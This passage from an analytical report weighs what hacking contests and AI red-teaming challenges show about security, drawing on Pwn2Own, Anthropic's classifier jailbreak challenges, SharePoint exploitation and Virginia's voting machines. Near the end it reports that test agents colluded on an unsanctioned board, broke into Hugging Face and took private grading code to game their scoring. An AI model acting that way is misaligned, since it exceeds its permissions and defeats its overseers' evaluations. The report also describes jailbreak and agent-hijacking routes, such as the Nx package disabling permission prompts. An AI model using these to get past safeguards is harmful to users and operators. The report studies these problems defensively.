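| The maker had changed the product | This version resists this attack, but older ones may not |
| The exploit works only some of the time | The flaw exists, and a patient attacker could use it |
| The contest set-up differed from the team's own | The flaw probably exists |
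| The team, or its AI tool, was wrong about the flaw | Very little |
| A defence stopped the attack | The defence works against at least this attack |

Only the last row is evidence that a defence worked, and a bare record of failure doesn't show which row applies. Tsuji also says that teams get into Pwn2Own only after finding an unknown flaw and getting the organiser to accept it. A failed entry therefore means that a capable team thought it had a way in, which is, if anything, a slightly worse sign for the product than no entry.

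A lack of entries is hard to interpret too. Antipov reports that nobody registered to attack the iPhone 17 at the contest in Ireland, despite a prize of up to $300,000. Perhaps nobody had a working exploit, or perhaps anyone who had one preferred to keep it or sell it to a broker for far more. In either case, the contest provides no new evidence about the iPhone's security.

### The rule of three

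Many failures are better evidence than one, and a simple calculation shows how much better. Suppose *n* attempts all fail, and that each had the same probability *p* of success, independently of the others. The chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 5%, since with any higher rate an unbroken run of failures would have been even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

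*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If 300 attempts fail, the upper bound is 1%, and if 3,000 fail, it is 0.1%.

The approximation doesn't work for a single attempt, but the exact formula gives a bound of 95%. The failure in Berlin is therefore strong evidence only against an exploit that works more than 19 times out of 20, and one that works half the time could easily have failed there.

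Even after 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be 1%. At that rate, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 95% chance that at least one of the next 300 succeeds. An upper bound of 1% might satisfy someone who expects a single attack, but not a company whose product faces thousands.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts were independent and alike, which is rarely true. Suppose the 300 attempts came from ten people who each tried 30 variations on one idea, and that all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together. The 300 attempts then count as only ten, and the upper bound is 26% rather than 1%.

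Adaptive attackers cause a more serious problem because they learn from each failure, so their chance of success rises as they go. For example, a filter might take 400 failed attempts to understand, after which half of all attempts get through. An organiser who stopped the contest after 300 attempts would calculate an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, although the filter would start failing 100 attempts later. This is a realistic worry, since Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past most of the published defences they tested.

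Software testers face the same difficulty in fuzzing, where one program feeds another enormous numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) studied residual risk, the chance that a campaign that has found no errors would find one if it ran a little longer. The simplest fuzzers ignore the results of earlier inputs, so something like the rule of three works for them. Greybox fuzzers, however, keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and generate more like it, which makes them increasingly likely to hit a given error.

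Böhme and colleagues found that estimates designed for the simple fuzzers substantially understate the risk in these adaptive campaigns. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing too early, when reaching the desired level of risk would take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. Human attackers adapt in more ways than fuzzers do, so there is little reason to expect these estimates to work better in a contest.

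They recommend that testers estimate the chance that the next input reaches new code, whether or not it reveals an error. This gives an upper bound on the residual risk. In an earlier paper, *STADS* (2018), Böhme adapted a method from ecology to estimate this chance. The probability that the next animal a biologist catches belongs to a new species is roughly the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the total number of animals caught. Likewise, if a simple fuzzer has tried 10,000 inputs and reached 50 parts of the program exactly once each, the chance that the next input reaches a new part is about 0.5%. Adaptive fuzzers need a more complicated version.

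The organiser of an AI contest could apply the same idea by recording partial progress, such as attacks that get past one filter but not the next. If contestants are still getting further every day when the contest closes, the lack of a winner is weak evidence that the system is secure.

### Estimating the flaws nobody has shown

When contestants do find flaws, the overlap between their findings can help to estimate how many remain. The method is the one biologists use to count fish. If one team finds *n*₁ flaws, another finds *n*₂, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

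*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1

Suppose the first team finds five flaws, the second finds four, and two are on both lists. The second team found two of the first team's five flaws, or 40%. If it also found about 40% of all the flaws, there are about ten in total. The formula corrects for a bias in small samples by adding 1 to each count and subtracting 1 from the result, which gives a lower estimate of (6 × 5)/3 − 1 = 9. The teams found seven different flaws between them, so about two remain undiscovered.

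With such small numbers, the estimate changes a lot if the two lists share one more or one fewer flaw. It would be 14 if they shared only one flaw and 6.5 if they shared three.

The formula also assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Contestants have good reason not to search independently, because a flaw earns less if another team also submits it. Tsuji's team therefore looked for products that rivals were likely to avoid. If teams also try to avoid each other's flaws within a product, by searching in unusual places or leaving out flaws they expect others to submit, their findings will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

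AI tools have the opposite effect. Tsuji says that people who use the same model now find broadly similar flaws. Two teams with the same tool may therefore have long lists that mostly match. The estimate will then be too low, because both teams miss the flaws that the tool misses. Differences in difficulty also lower the estimate, since both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

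Pwn2Own also produces little of the data the formula needs. Each team shows a single working attack on a product and keeps its other findings to itself, as Trend Micro learned from the teams that attacked Megatron Bridge. When two teams each show one flaw, the formula estimates a total of one if the flaws match and three if they don't, even when the product has hundreds.

Longer chains would be more useful if outsiders knew how many flaws they shared. In Ireland, VinSOC used five flaws against Oracle's database and Ikotas Labs used seven. The formula gives a total of seven flaws if all five of VinSOC's were among Ikotas Labs' seven, and 47 if the two chains had none in common. These flaws are not a random sample either, because each team chose flaws that worked together.

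The prize money doesn't show how much the chains overlapped. Antipov puts Ikotas Labs' total winnings at $361,000. The Pixel accounted for $300,000 and Codex for $40,000, which leaves $21,000 for the Samsung phone and Oracle's database together. The first prize for the database alone was $40,000, but the organiser pays less both for later wins and for collisions, which are attacks that use flaws somebody already knew about. It can also withhold the technical details for 90 days, until January 2027, while Oracle works on fixes.

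The organiser could publish the overlap sooner without helping attackers. It receives a full description of every winning chain, so it could report how many flaws two chains shared without revealing the flaws themselves. It could also pay teams a small amount for their unused flaws. This would provide better data for the formula and show the makers more flaws to fix.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

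An unbroken product is more reassuring if separate researchers usually find the same flaws, because criminals would then be unlikely to know of many flaws that a well-attended contest had missed. If researchers seldom find the same flaws, somebody could hold a working exploit for years while competitors in one contest after another found nothing.

Two studies from 2017 measured how often this rediscovery happens. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart for the US research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. On average, the exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years after discovery. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a collection like this. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, used records of more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome browser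 and Android, and found that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

Much of the difference between 5.7% and 20% probably comes from whose flaws the studies counted. Ablon and Bogart could see only public rediscoveries, so they missed anyone else who found a flaw and kept quiet. Their collection also came from specialists, who may look where others don't. The flaws in the other study came largely from products that many people were already searching and reporting on. Even at the higher rate, four out of five flaws would have no second known discoverer within a year.

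These rates may be out of date now that so many people search for flaws with AI. Muncaster cites Google figures showing that monthly disclosures of software flaws doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July. In Berlin, several of the 11 entries against coding agents relied on flaws that others had already found. This suggests that rediscovery is more common in a new product that many people are searching with similar tools. It does not give a yearly rediscovery rate, because the teams were all preparing attacks on the same three products for the same event.

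If so, when teams find nothing in such a product, that is better evidence of security than it would have been in 2017, at least for flaws that work alone. Tsuji says that teams still differ greatly in how well they combine several flaws into a working attack. A contest could therefore find most of a product's individual flaws and still miss a chain that a better team would have built from them.

### Five days unbroken

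Attackers in Anthropic's tests of its "constitutional classifiers" failed for months before somebody succeeded. The classifiers are filters that check both what a user asks a model and what it answers. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

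Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, objected to this definition of success because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The accompanying paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, explains that universal jailbreaks are dangerous because they help with harmful processes that require many exchanges with a model, such as making illegal substances on a large scale. That is a good reason to worry about them most, but someone who already knows most of a process may need only one answer.

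The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic built an improved version and tested it on 10,000 generated attacks. About 440 of them (4.4%) succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers. A system can therefore have no known universal jailbreak and still give harmful answers fairly often to people who attack it.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack an improved version online. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a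 total of $55,000.

Anthropic counts as participants only the 339 people who passed at least one level, and they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Altogether, 13,960 people tried the challenge and spent more than 10,000 hours on it. The smaller group is the better measure of serious effort, but an organiser who wanted to make an unbroken system sound impressive could quote the larger group's figures.

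The public result is compatible with the earlier failures. After 183 people failed in the first test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the share who could find a universal jailbreak. In the public challenge, one of the 339 entrants (0.3%) found one. If that was also the true rate in the first test, there was a 58% chance that all 183 would fail. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different versions, questions and participants, but the first test was too small to rule out a success rate as low as the second's.

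If Anthropic had run the challenge for five days instead of seven, it could have reported again that nobody had broken the system. The successes came a few days after it offered the prizes, so the money may have attracted better attackers, as it seems to have done at the first Pwn2Own. Or the attacks may have taken that long to develop.

The automated grader could also have missed a success. It checked whether each answer was detailed enough, but it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that running the grader again would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Most participants got around the problem by resubmitting, and Anthropic regraded the entries of the two people who had stopped one level short of the end. This was sensible because when almost nobody wins, one grading mistake can decide whether a system counts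 as unbroken.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could update them and investigate people who repeatedly set them off. Both points are fair, but a real attacker would have no seven-day deadline and no reason to tell Anthropic about a method that worked.

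Anthropic has since developed a version of the system that uses much less compute and refuses only 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. Red-teamers have spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, less than half the time participants spent on the 2025 challenge. No attack has produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. If testers found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as in the old version, one per 3,700 hours, there would still be a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The new version may well be stronger, especially if its testers were more skilled, but the absence of a universal jailbreak is only weak evidence of that.

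## Are the flaws fixed, and do real attackers use them?

A flaw found at a contest remains dangerous until the product's maker fixes it and customers install the fix. After Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2025, makers of AI products took two to five months to fix the flaws with the best public records. A contestant also hacked SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program. Microsoft's first fix was incomplete, and that July attackers broke into more than 400 organisations.

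### From the stage to the customer

A product's maker has 90 days to fix a flaw demonstrated at a contest, but accounts of the SharePoint case differ on when Microsoft got the details. Briefly's *Blame a leak for Microsoft SharePoint attacks*, quoting The Register, reports that Microsoft had the working exploit on the day of the demonstration.

The organiser's advisories, its notices about individual flaws, give a later starting date. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Microsoft SharePoint ToolPane Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) dates the report to Microsoft to 29 May, 13 days after the demonstration. Microsoft's first patch therefore came 40 days after the report and 53 days after the demonstration. The contest date is the better starting point for judging how long users were exposed, so the table counts from 17 May, when the event ended according to Techzine.

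| Product | Date of fix or public notice (2025) | Days after the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SharePoint | 8 July (incomplete fix) | 52 |
| Nvidia Container Toolkit | 17 July | 61 at most |
| Nvidia Triton | 20 August | 95 at most |
| Redis | 3 October | 139 |

The Nvidia dates are upper limits because they are the dates on which the flaws became public, and Nvidia may have had the fixes ready earlier. The first is the publication date in GCVE's record. The second comes from Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025), which covers a flaw in a program that runs models for other software to use. The date for the database Redis comes from Beazley Security (2025).

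The 90-day limit doesn't guarantee a fix within 90 days, and Redis missed it. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Redis Lua Use-After-Free Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives 5 June as the date of the report, so the deadline was 3 September. Redis released its fix a month later, and the organiser held back its advisory until 6 October. Waiting was probably the right decision. CPO Magazine's *Redis Critical Vulnerability Exposes over 60,000 Instances to RCE* gives an idea of how many servers an attacker could have tried if the organiser had published on time, before the fix was available.

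The Redis flaw had been in the code for about 13 years. SC Media's *Critical 9.9 Redis vulnerability enables remote code execution* describes an attacker who has to log in first, whereas the organiser's advisory says no login is necessary. Both can be right because, as Beazley Security points out, Redis doesn't require a login by default. A company that had turned logins on was therefore much safer than one that hadn't.

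It is too early to tell whether AI makers fixed flaws faster in 2026. The 90-day period for the Berlin flaws ended in mid-August, and the period for the Irish flaws ends in January 2027. OpenAI has fixed the Codex flaw that Ikotas Labs used in Berlin, but Trend Micro reports that one of the two flaws used against Ollama there was known and unpatched when the contest began. These two cases aren't enough to show a trend.

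Customers then take more time to install the fix. Trend Micro's *Lessons in Resilience from the Race to Patch SharePoint Vulnerabilities* grouped companies by size, and even the fastest group took 22 days on average to install patches. At that speed, a company running Redis would have stayed exposed for about 161 days after the contest. Trend Micro has a commercial interest in this delay, but 22 days is plausible for a company that has to test an update before using it with important data.

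### SharePoint, May to July 2025

Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a researcher at the Vietnamese company Viettel Cyber Security, hacked SharePoint on 16 May using two flaws, one that let him bypass the login and another that let him run code on the server. He won $100,000. The flaws affected customers who ran SharePoint on their own servers, but not the version that Microsoft hosts.

| Date (2025) | What happened |
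|---|---|
| 16 May | Khoa demonstrates the attack in Berlin |
| About 24 June | Microsoft's security partners could first have received details |
| 7 July | Earliest attempted attacks that Microsoft identified |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases its first patches |
| Mid-July | Code White, a German security company, shows it can reproduce the attack |
| 18 July | Eye Security, a Dutch company, reports real break-ins, and one group starts to deploy ransomware |
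| 20 July | The US government adds a related flaw to its list of exploited ones |
| By 22 July | Microsoft releases fuller patches for all supported versions |

The July patches blocked the attack Khoa had shown but left other ways to reach the same weaknesses. Trend Micro says the two flaws behind the later attacks "build on" the two from the contest. The later flaws received new identification numbers, so someone who searched a list of exploited flaws for only the original numbers could miss part of the link between the contest and the attacks. Attackers also used the original flaws. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) names three groups based in China that tried them, two of which it considers state actors.

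Attackers stole the cryptographic keys that a SharePoint server uses to recognise its own data. With these keys they could return even after a customer had installed the patch, so Microsoft told customers to replace the keys too. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, advised organisations that couldn't turn on a particular malware scanner to disconnect their public servers. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025), a Reuters report, said around 100 organisations had been targeted after the first weekend. By August there were more than 400 victims, including the agency that maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile.

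Reports of widespread attacks came only ten days after the first patch. Given the 22-day average, many customers would not have installed even a perfect patch by then. Because this patch was incomplete, customers who had installed it promptly were exposed too.

The organiser's process did not catch the mistake in time. A second advisory from Zero Day Initiative dates the report of one of the new flaws to 24 July, six days after Eye Security noticed the break-ins. Trend Micro told Reuters that patches "will occasionally fail" and that makers were responsible for effective repairs. That is fair, but the person who wrote the exploit is often best placed to notice an incomplete repair, so an organiser could pay winners a little extra to attack the fix before its release.

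### Did the attackers learn from the contest?

Someone watching the competition in Berlin would have learned little more than that SharePoint could be hacked. Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) reports that details were still scarce in mid-July and that nobody had published the exploit code. The attackers must have got the technical details some other way or found the flaws themselves.

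People often learn about a flaw by comparing a patched program with the old version to see what the maker changed. Many of the attacks after 8 July could have started this way, including the ones that got around the patch, but the attempts on 7 July couldn't have, because there was no public patch yet.

Childs, who speaks for the contest's organiser, suspects a leak. Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws so they can prepare protection for their customers. According to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*, he said the first details go out two weeks before a patch. The attempted attacks began shortly after those details would have gone out.

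Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), a Bloomberg report, gives this theory some support. At least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme, and a 2021 Chinese law requires companies and researchers to report flaws to the government within 48 hours. Microsoft had accused a Chinese member of a leak in 2012 and suspected at least two others in 2021. After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stopped sending demonstration code to members in countries with such reporting laws.

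According to the same report, Chinese members received information at least 24 hours before a patch, a much shorter minimum than Childs's two weeks. Either schedule would have allowed a leak by 7 July, but one day is very little time to prepare attacks unless the leak included working code. Microsoft has not confirmed a leak, and its spokesman said there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

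Childs also has a reason to look for the leak at Microsoft. Viettel, which belongs to Vietnam's military, and the organiser also had the details. Trend Micro says its customers were protected against the attacks from May onward, so filters based on the flaws were in use for weeks before the patch, and a filter can reveal something about the attack it blocks. There is no evidence that anyone learned of the flaws from Viettel or from a filter, but an investigator would have to rule out these routes too.

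The attackers may also have found the flaws independently. Herr, Schneier and Morris found that up to 20% of flaws in popular software had a second discoverer within a year. If that chance is spread evenly over the year, the chance of rediscovery in the 52 days between the demonstration and the first attempts is 1 − 0.8^(52/365), or about 3%. That makes coincidence look unlikely, particularly as the attempts began the day before the patch. But the rate is an average, and it could be higher for SharePoint, which state hackers had studied for years. A group that already knew about the flaws might also have hurried to use them after hearing about the Berlin demonstration, because it would have expected a patch soon.

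A leak seems the most likely explanation for the first attempts, but it isn't likely enough to treat as established. If the leak came through Microsoft's partner programme, the contest had little to do with it, because the same partners would also have learned of a flaw reported privately. Either way, Khoa demonstrated a flaw that real attackers used within two months. When Childs announced the 2026 contest, he cited the attacks as proof that people look for such flaws "with great interest".

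### The iPhone flaw from the Tianfu Cup

The evidence that attackers benefited from a contest is stronger for the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese counterpart to Pwn2Own. Qixun Zhao of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 won $200,000 there on 17 November 2018 for an attack on the iPhone. Beer (2019), of Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, found in *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 5* that an attack on real victims relied on the same flaw. Apple fixed the flaw on 22 January 2019, 66 days after the contest.

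Techdirt's *Chinese Government's Hacker Competition Is Being Used To Find Exploits* (2021) reports that the attackers targeted Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, and that the attacks began immediately after Zhao's win and continued until the fix. It draws on an investigation by MIT Technology Review, which also reported that the US government had reached the same conclusion. Zhao denied any involvement. According to Threatpost, he said he couldn't remember who had received the exploit code and suggested that the attackers had probably used it after Apple's fix, but Google and Apple both documented earlier use.

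Beer calls the case a "three way collision" because his colleague Brandon Azad also found the flaw independently and reported it to Apple on 6 December. At the 20% yearly rate, the chance of a rediscovery within those 19 days was about 1%. Azad probably found the flaw so soon because it was unusually easy to find. Apple had added an unfinished feature in 2014, and anyone who tried to use it as intended would have crashed the phone. The attackers could therefore have found the flaw themselves, and the timing alone doesn't prove that they copied Zhao.

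The exploit code is better evidence of copying. Beer noticed that Zhao and the attackers had used the same technique where Azad had chosen a different one. The attackers also switched to this flaw although they already had a working attack on iPhones. Beer thinks they switched because the new attack was much more reliable, which suggests that they would have welcomed it from someone else. Copying is the most likely explanation given the timing and the American conclusion, although two skilled people can make the same technical choice independently.

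The two contests differ in who can get the exploit before the flaw is fixed. At Pwn2Own, the organiser passes it to the product's maker straight away, and its business depends on makers trusting it to do so. The founder of Qihoo 360 had criticised researchers for taking their discoveries to foreign competitions and argued that zero-days should stay in China to preserve their "strategic value". A contest run on that principle can supply attackers with exploits. Whether a contest benefits security therefore depends partly on who receives the winning code, and when.

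### How often do contest flaws lead to attacks?

The SharePoint and iPhone flaws are famous because attackers used them. A fairer test would take all the flaws from a contest and count how many were used in real attacks.

CISA keeps a public list of known exploited vulnerabilities and adds a flaw when it has reliable evidence of attacks. Rapid7 reports that on 20 July 2025 CISA added one of the flaws that bypassed Microsoft's first SharePoint patch. The two best-known AI flaws from the same contest, in Nvidia's Container Toolkit (CVE-2025-23266) and Redis (CVE-2025-49844), do not seem to be on the list. CISA also gives flaws a separate exploitation rating. The Nvidia flaw was rated "none" in a record that GCVE last updated in February 2026. In March 2026, CISA recorded that a demonstration existed for the Redis flaw, which is one step below active attacks.

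Private organisations that track attacks disagree with CISA about Redis.

| Date | Source | Status of the Redis flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | Beazley Security | No confirmed attacks |
| October 2025 | NCSC Ireland | Not on the US list |
| 15 October 2025 | KEVIntel | Attacked |
| 23 December 2025 | VulnCheck | Attacked |
| 20 March 2026 | CISA's rating | Demonstration only |

NCSC Ireland is the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, and KEVIntel is a private list that GCVE reproduces. Exploit Intelligence Platform's *CVE-2025-49844*, which cites VulnCheck's list, also marks the flaw as confirmed in ransomware attacks, but KEVIntel lists its use in malware as unknown. Private lists can include a flaw on weaker evidence than a government agency would accept. Somebody has probably used this flaw to attack Redis servers, but it is unclear how many servers were attacked.

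KEVIntel's entry came 12 days after Redis released the fix, so the attackers may well have learned about the flaw from the fix, without needing a leak from the contest. This can happen after any disclosure, because attackers can use a fix to work out how to attack customers who haven't installed it.

The Nvidia flaw has a better record, possibly because it is harder to reach. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) says an attacker must already be able to run code on the target system. That is hard at a company that runs only its own programs, but easy at a cloud service that rents out processors for AI, where any customer can run code. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reports that the security company Wiz, whose researchers won $30,000 for the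 exploit, was mainly worried about such services.

The security company VulnCheck found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of all recorded flaws, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). At that rate, we would expect attackers to have exploited 0.4 of the 28 zero-days from Berlin in 2025. They exploited at least two (both of Khoa's), or three if the private trackers are right about Redis, which would be 11% of the total.

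Khoa's two flaws belong to a single attack, so counting them as one case is fairer and gives two cases out of 27. If each of the 27 had an independent 1.4% chance of being attacked, the chance of two or more being attacked would be about 5%. This suggests that attackers use contest flaws more often than average flaws, but it is weak evidence from a single contest, and people look at that contest partly because of SharePoint. Attackers may also have used some of the other 25 flaws without anyone noticing.

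A higher rate among contest flaws wouldn't be surprising, because VulnCheck's figure covers every recorded flaw, including minor ones in obscure programs, while contestants have to take control of widely used products. A better comparison would be with equally severe flaws in equally popular software, and the rate for contest flaws might then look ordinary.

For AI products alone, there are only two cases to calculate with, the Redis flaw and the Nvidia flaw. Even if attackers have never used either one, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 78% on the share of such flaws that attackers use. Their absence from the US list is therefore compatible with nearly any level of risk.

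Most attacks have nothing to do with contests. By mid-November, the year's recorded flaws numbered more than 100,000. If attackers exploited 1.4% of them, that is about 1,400 flaws. The three Pwn2Own contests of 2026 produced 221 zero-days. Even if attackers had used all of them, at least five-sixths of the exploited flaws would have come from somewhere else.

### Routes that real attackers take

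Contests most closely resemble real attacks when the target is a server that attackers can reach over a network, as SharePoint was and Redis often is. The contestants who broke LiteLLM and Chroma in Berlin also attacked over a network, so companies that run such products have good reason to follow the results.

The match between contest flaws and real attacks is looser for AI programs on a developer's own machine. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, reports an attack on Ray, software that spreads AI computations over many processors. Ray used a weak check to tell whether a request came from a web browser, so a malicious web page could reach a copy that wasn't on the public internet. CISA listed the flaw in August 2026. Ray was not a target in Berlin that year. The rules for programs that run models would probably have excluded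 an attack like this because the victim has to visit a page, though contestants could use web pages against coding agents.

Many attackers don't need a new flaw. Trend Micro found that strangers can use or tamper with many of the Ollama servers on the internet because the owners left them open. Connecting to an open server would earn nothing at Pwn2Own, since it breaks no protection, but it may leave the owner with a large bill or a corrupted model. Installing every patch on the day of its release wouldn't prevent this.

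Exploit contests also seldom test attacks that use stolen credentials. In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chat tool for sales teams, to copy customer data from companies that had connected it to their Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers said that more than 700 organisations might be affected. The tokens worked as designed, so a contest to find flaws in Drift could have ended that same week without a winner.

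Attackers can also tamper with software that developers trust. That same month, somebody published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building programs. The security company StepSecurity reported that the code looked for coding agents on the developer's machine, started them with permission requests switched off, and told them to search for files worth stealing. Pwn2Own's rules excluded attacks that needed the user to have switched those requests off, which makes sense for testing the agent's defences. But the Nx attackers didn't need the user to do this, because their code was already running on the machine and could switch the requests off itself.

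Prompt competitions wouldn't have caught this either. They test whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in something it reads, but the Nx code prompted the agent directly, as if it were the user. A model trained to ignore instructions that strangers leave in files could still have obeyed. It might have helped if the agent had refused to collect passwords for anyone, or if it had been able to open only certain files.

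| Route | Real case | How contests test it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a server on the network | SharePoint, Redis | Often |
| Malicious web page | Ray | For coding agents, but not most other AI products |
| Server left open | Ollama | Hardly at all |
| Stolen access token | Drift | Hardly at all |
| Poisoned package | Nx | Only if it exploits a flaw in the target |

These cases don't show how common each route is, because investigators find some kinds of attack more easily than others. But a company with open servers or poorly guarded tokens should probably secure those first, since attackers can use them without the months of work that contestants put into an exploit.

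### When there is no outside attacker

All of these cases involve a person who wants to do harm. In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

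On 19 July, five agents built on the others' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code, according to OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026).

Nobody would have predicted this from the contests described so far. In a prize competition, a harmful action counts only if a contestant causes it, and at Pwn2Own a winning attack on a coding agent has to start from something the contestant controls. In both, the attacker is an outsider who turns the system against its user. At Hugging Face, nobody had planted an instruction, and OpenAI had not asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. An agent could resist every prompt injection in a competition and still do something similar to get a better score.

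Contests provide some indirect evidence, because a barrier that stops an intruder may also stop an agent. If a contestant finds a way out of a coding agent's sandbox, the agent might be able to use it too, and the maker's repair protects against both. But the contest doesn't show whether the agent would ever try to escape.

The figure of 700 out of 1,200 isn't a reliable estimate of the rate in other settings. The agents could read one another's messages, so their decisions weren't independent. They were also taking a hacking test, so breaking into a website may have seemed closer to their task than it would to an agent that books flights.

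To find out what agents do on their own initiative, testers have to give them difficult tasks with no attacker present and record what happens. OpenAI was running a test without an outside attacker when the break-in occurred, so containment has to be better than it was in July. Organisers of prize competitions could start by running each scenario many times with no attack planted in it. Any harmful actions in those runs would be the agent's own, and their frequency would show how many of the competition's "successful attacks" might have happened anyway.

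## Could regulators rely on the results?

At least one government has acted on what hackers did at DEF CON. In September 2017, about six weeks after that year's convention and only 59 days before an election, Virginia withdrew every paperless voting machine it still allowed. But state officials ran their own tests first, and they had been trying to get rid of the machines for years.

### Virginia's voting machines

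The Voting Village, introduced at DEF CON in July 2017, let anyone attack election equipment. The organisers acquired more than 25 pieces, according to DEF CON's *DEFCON 25 Voting Machine Hacking Village*, and most of the models were still widely used in American elections. One attendee posted the password for a system that Virginia used. Edgardo Cortés, the state's elections commissioner, told Congress that this convinced him he had to act before November (*Testimony of Edgardo Cortés*, 2017).

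The state had five models to test but no power to make anyone supply them. Local officials lent it four. It could not get the fifth, the Hart eSlate, from them or from the maker, which refused to provide one. *Fighting Election Fraud*, a report by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, quotes the state IT agency's finding that each device it analysed had "material risks" and that none seemed to leave a paper trail. Cortés asked the agency whether it would vouch for the machines' results in a disputed election, and it would not. The following week the elections board withdrew all five models, including the eSlate, which nobody had tested.

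The case against the machines was much older than the Voting Village. Cortés had told a congressional task force a month earlier that a 2007 law already stopped local officials from buying more of them. A 2016 law gave localities until July 2020 to stop using them, according to *State Investigates Security of Certain Voting Machines*, a notice from the Virginia Association of Counties (VACo). In 2015 Virginia had withdrawn another model, the WINVote, after a state employee with no experience of voting equipment manipulated one from an office down the hall. Verified Voting (2017), a non-profit group, reminded the board that many earlier security reviews had found flaws in the machines. Virginia had therefore already decided to stop using them, and DEF CON brought the change forward by almost three years. This doesn't show that a state would act on a hacking event alone.

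County officials objected to the cost and timing. VACo's *State Board of Elections Decertifies DRE Voting Machines* reports that the association warned the board that buying machines in the middle of a financial year would be hard. The state's press release, reprinted in Election Academy's *Virginia Decertifies DRE Machines* (2017), said the decision affected 22 localities, though Cortés said about 30 still used the machines. Most were poorer, more rural localities that had kept old machines because they couldn't afford new ones. When a regulator acts on a contest result, the cost may fall on the product's users rather than its maker.

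In 2018 the National Association of Secretaries of State complained that the Voting Village did not replicate states' networks or physical security. That is a good reason not to use the event to estimate how likely a stolen election is, since a hacker with a machine on a table has far more access than a voter in a booth, but it does not refute the claim that the machines had flaws. Not all senior officials shared the complaint. A secretary of state who attended wrote in the event's report (DEF CON, 2018) that officials had a responsibility to learn from hackers.

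Virginia held its November election on paper-based systems with no reported equipment problems. The election showed that the state could replace the machines in two months, but it did not show that the old ones would have failed.

### Governments and AI events

Governments have since begun to take part regularly in such events. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, quoted in CNAS's *Hackers in Vegas take on AI*, said that DEF CON used to be fairly fringe and that governments now participate in a significant way. So far they have used AI events mostly for research and publicity, not regulation.

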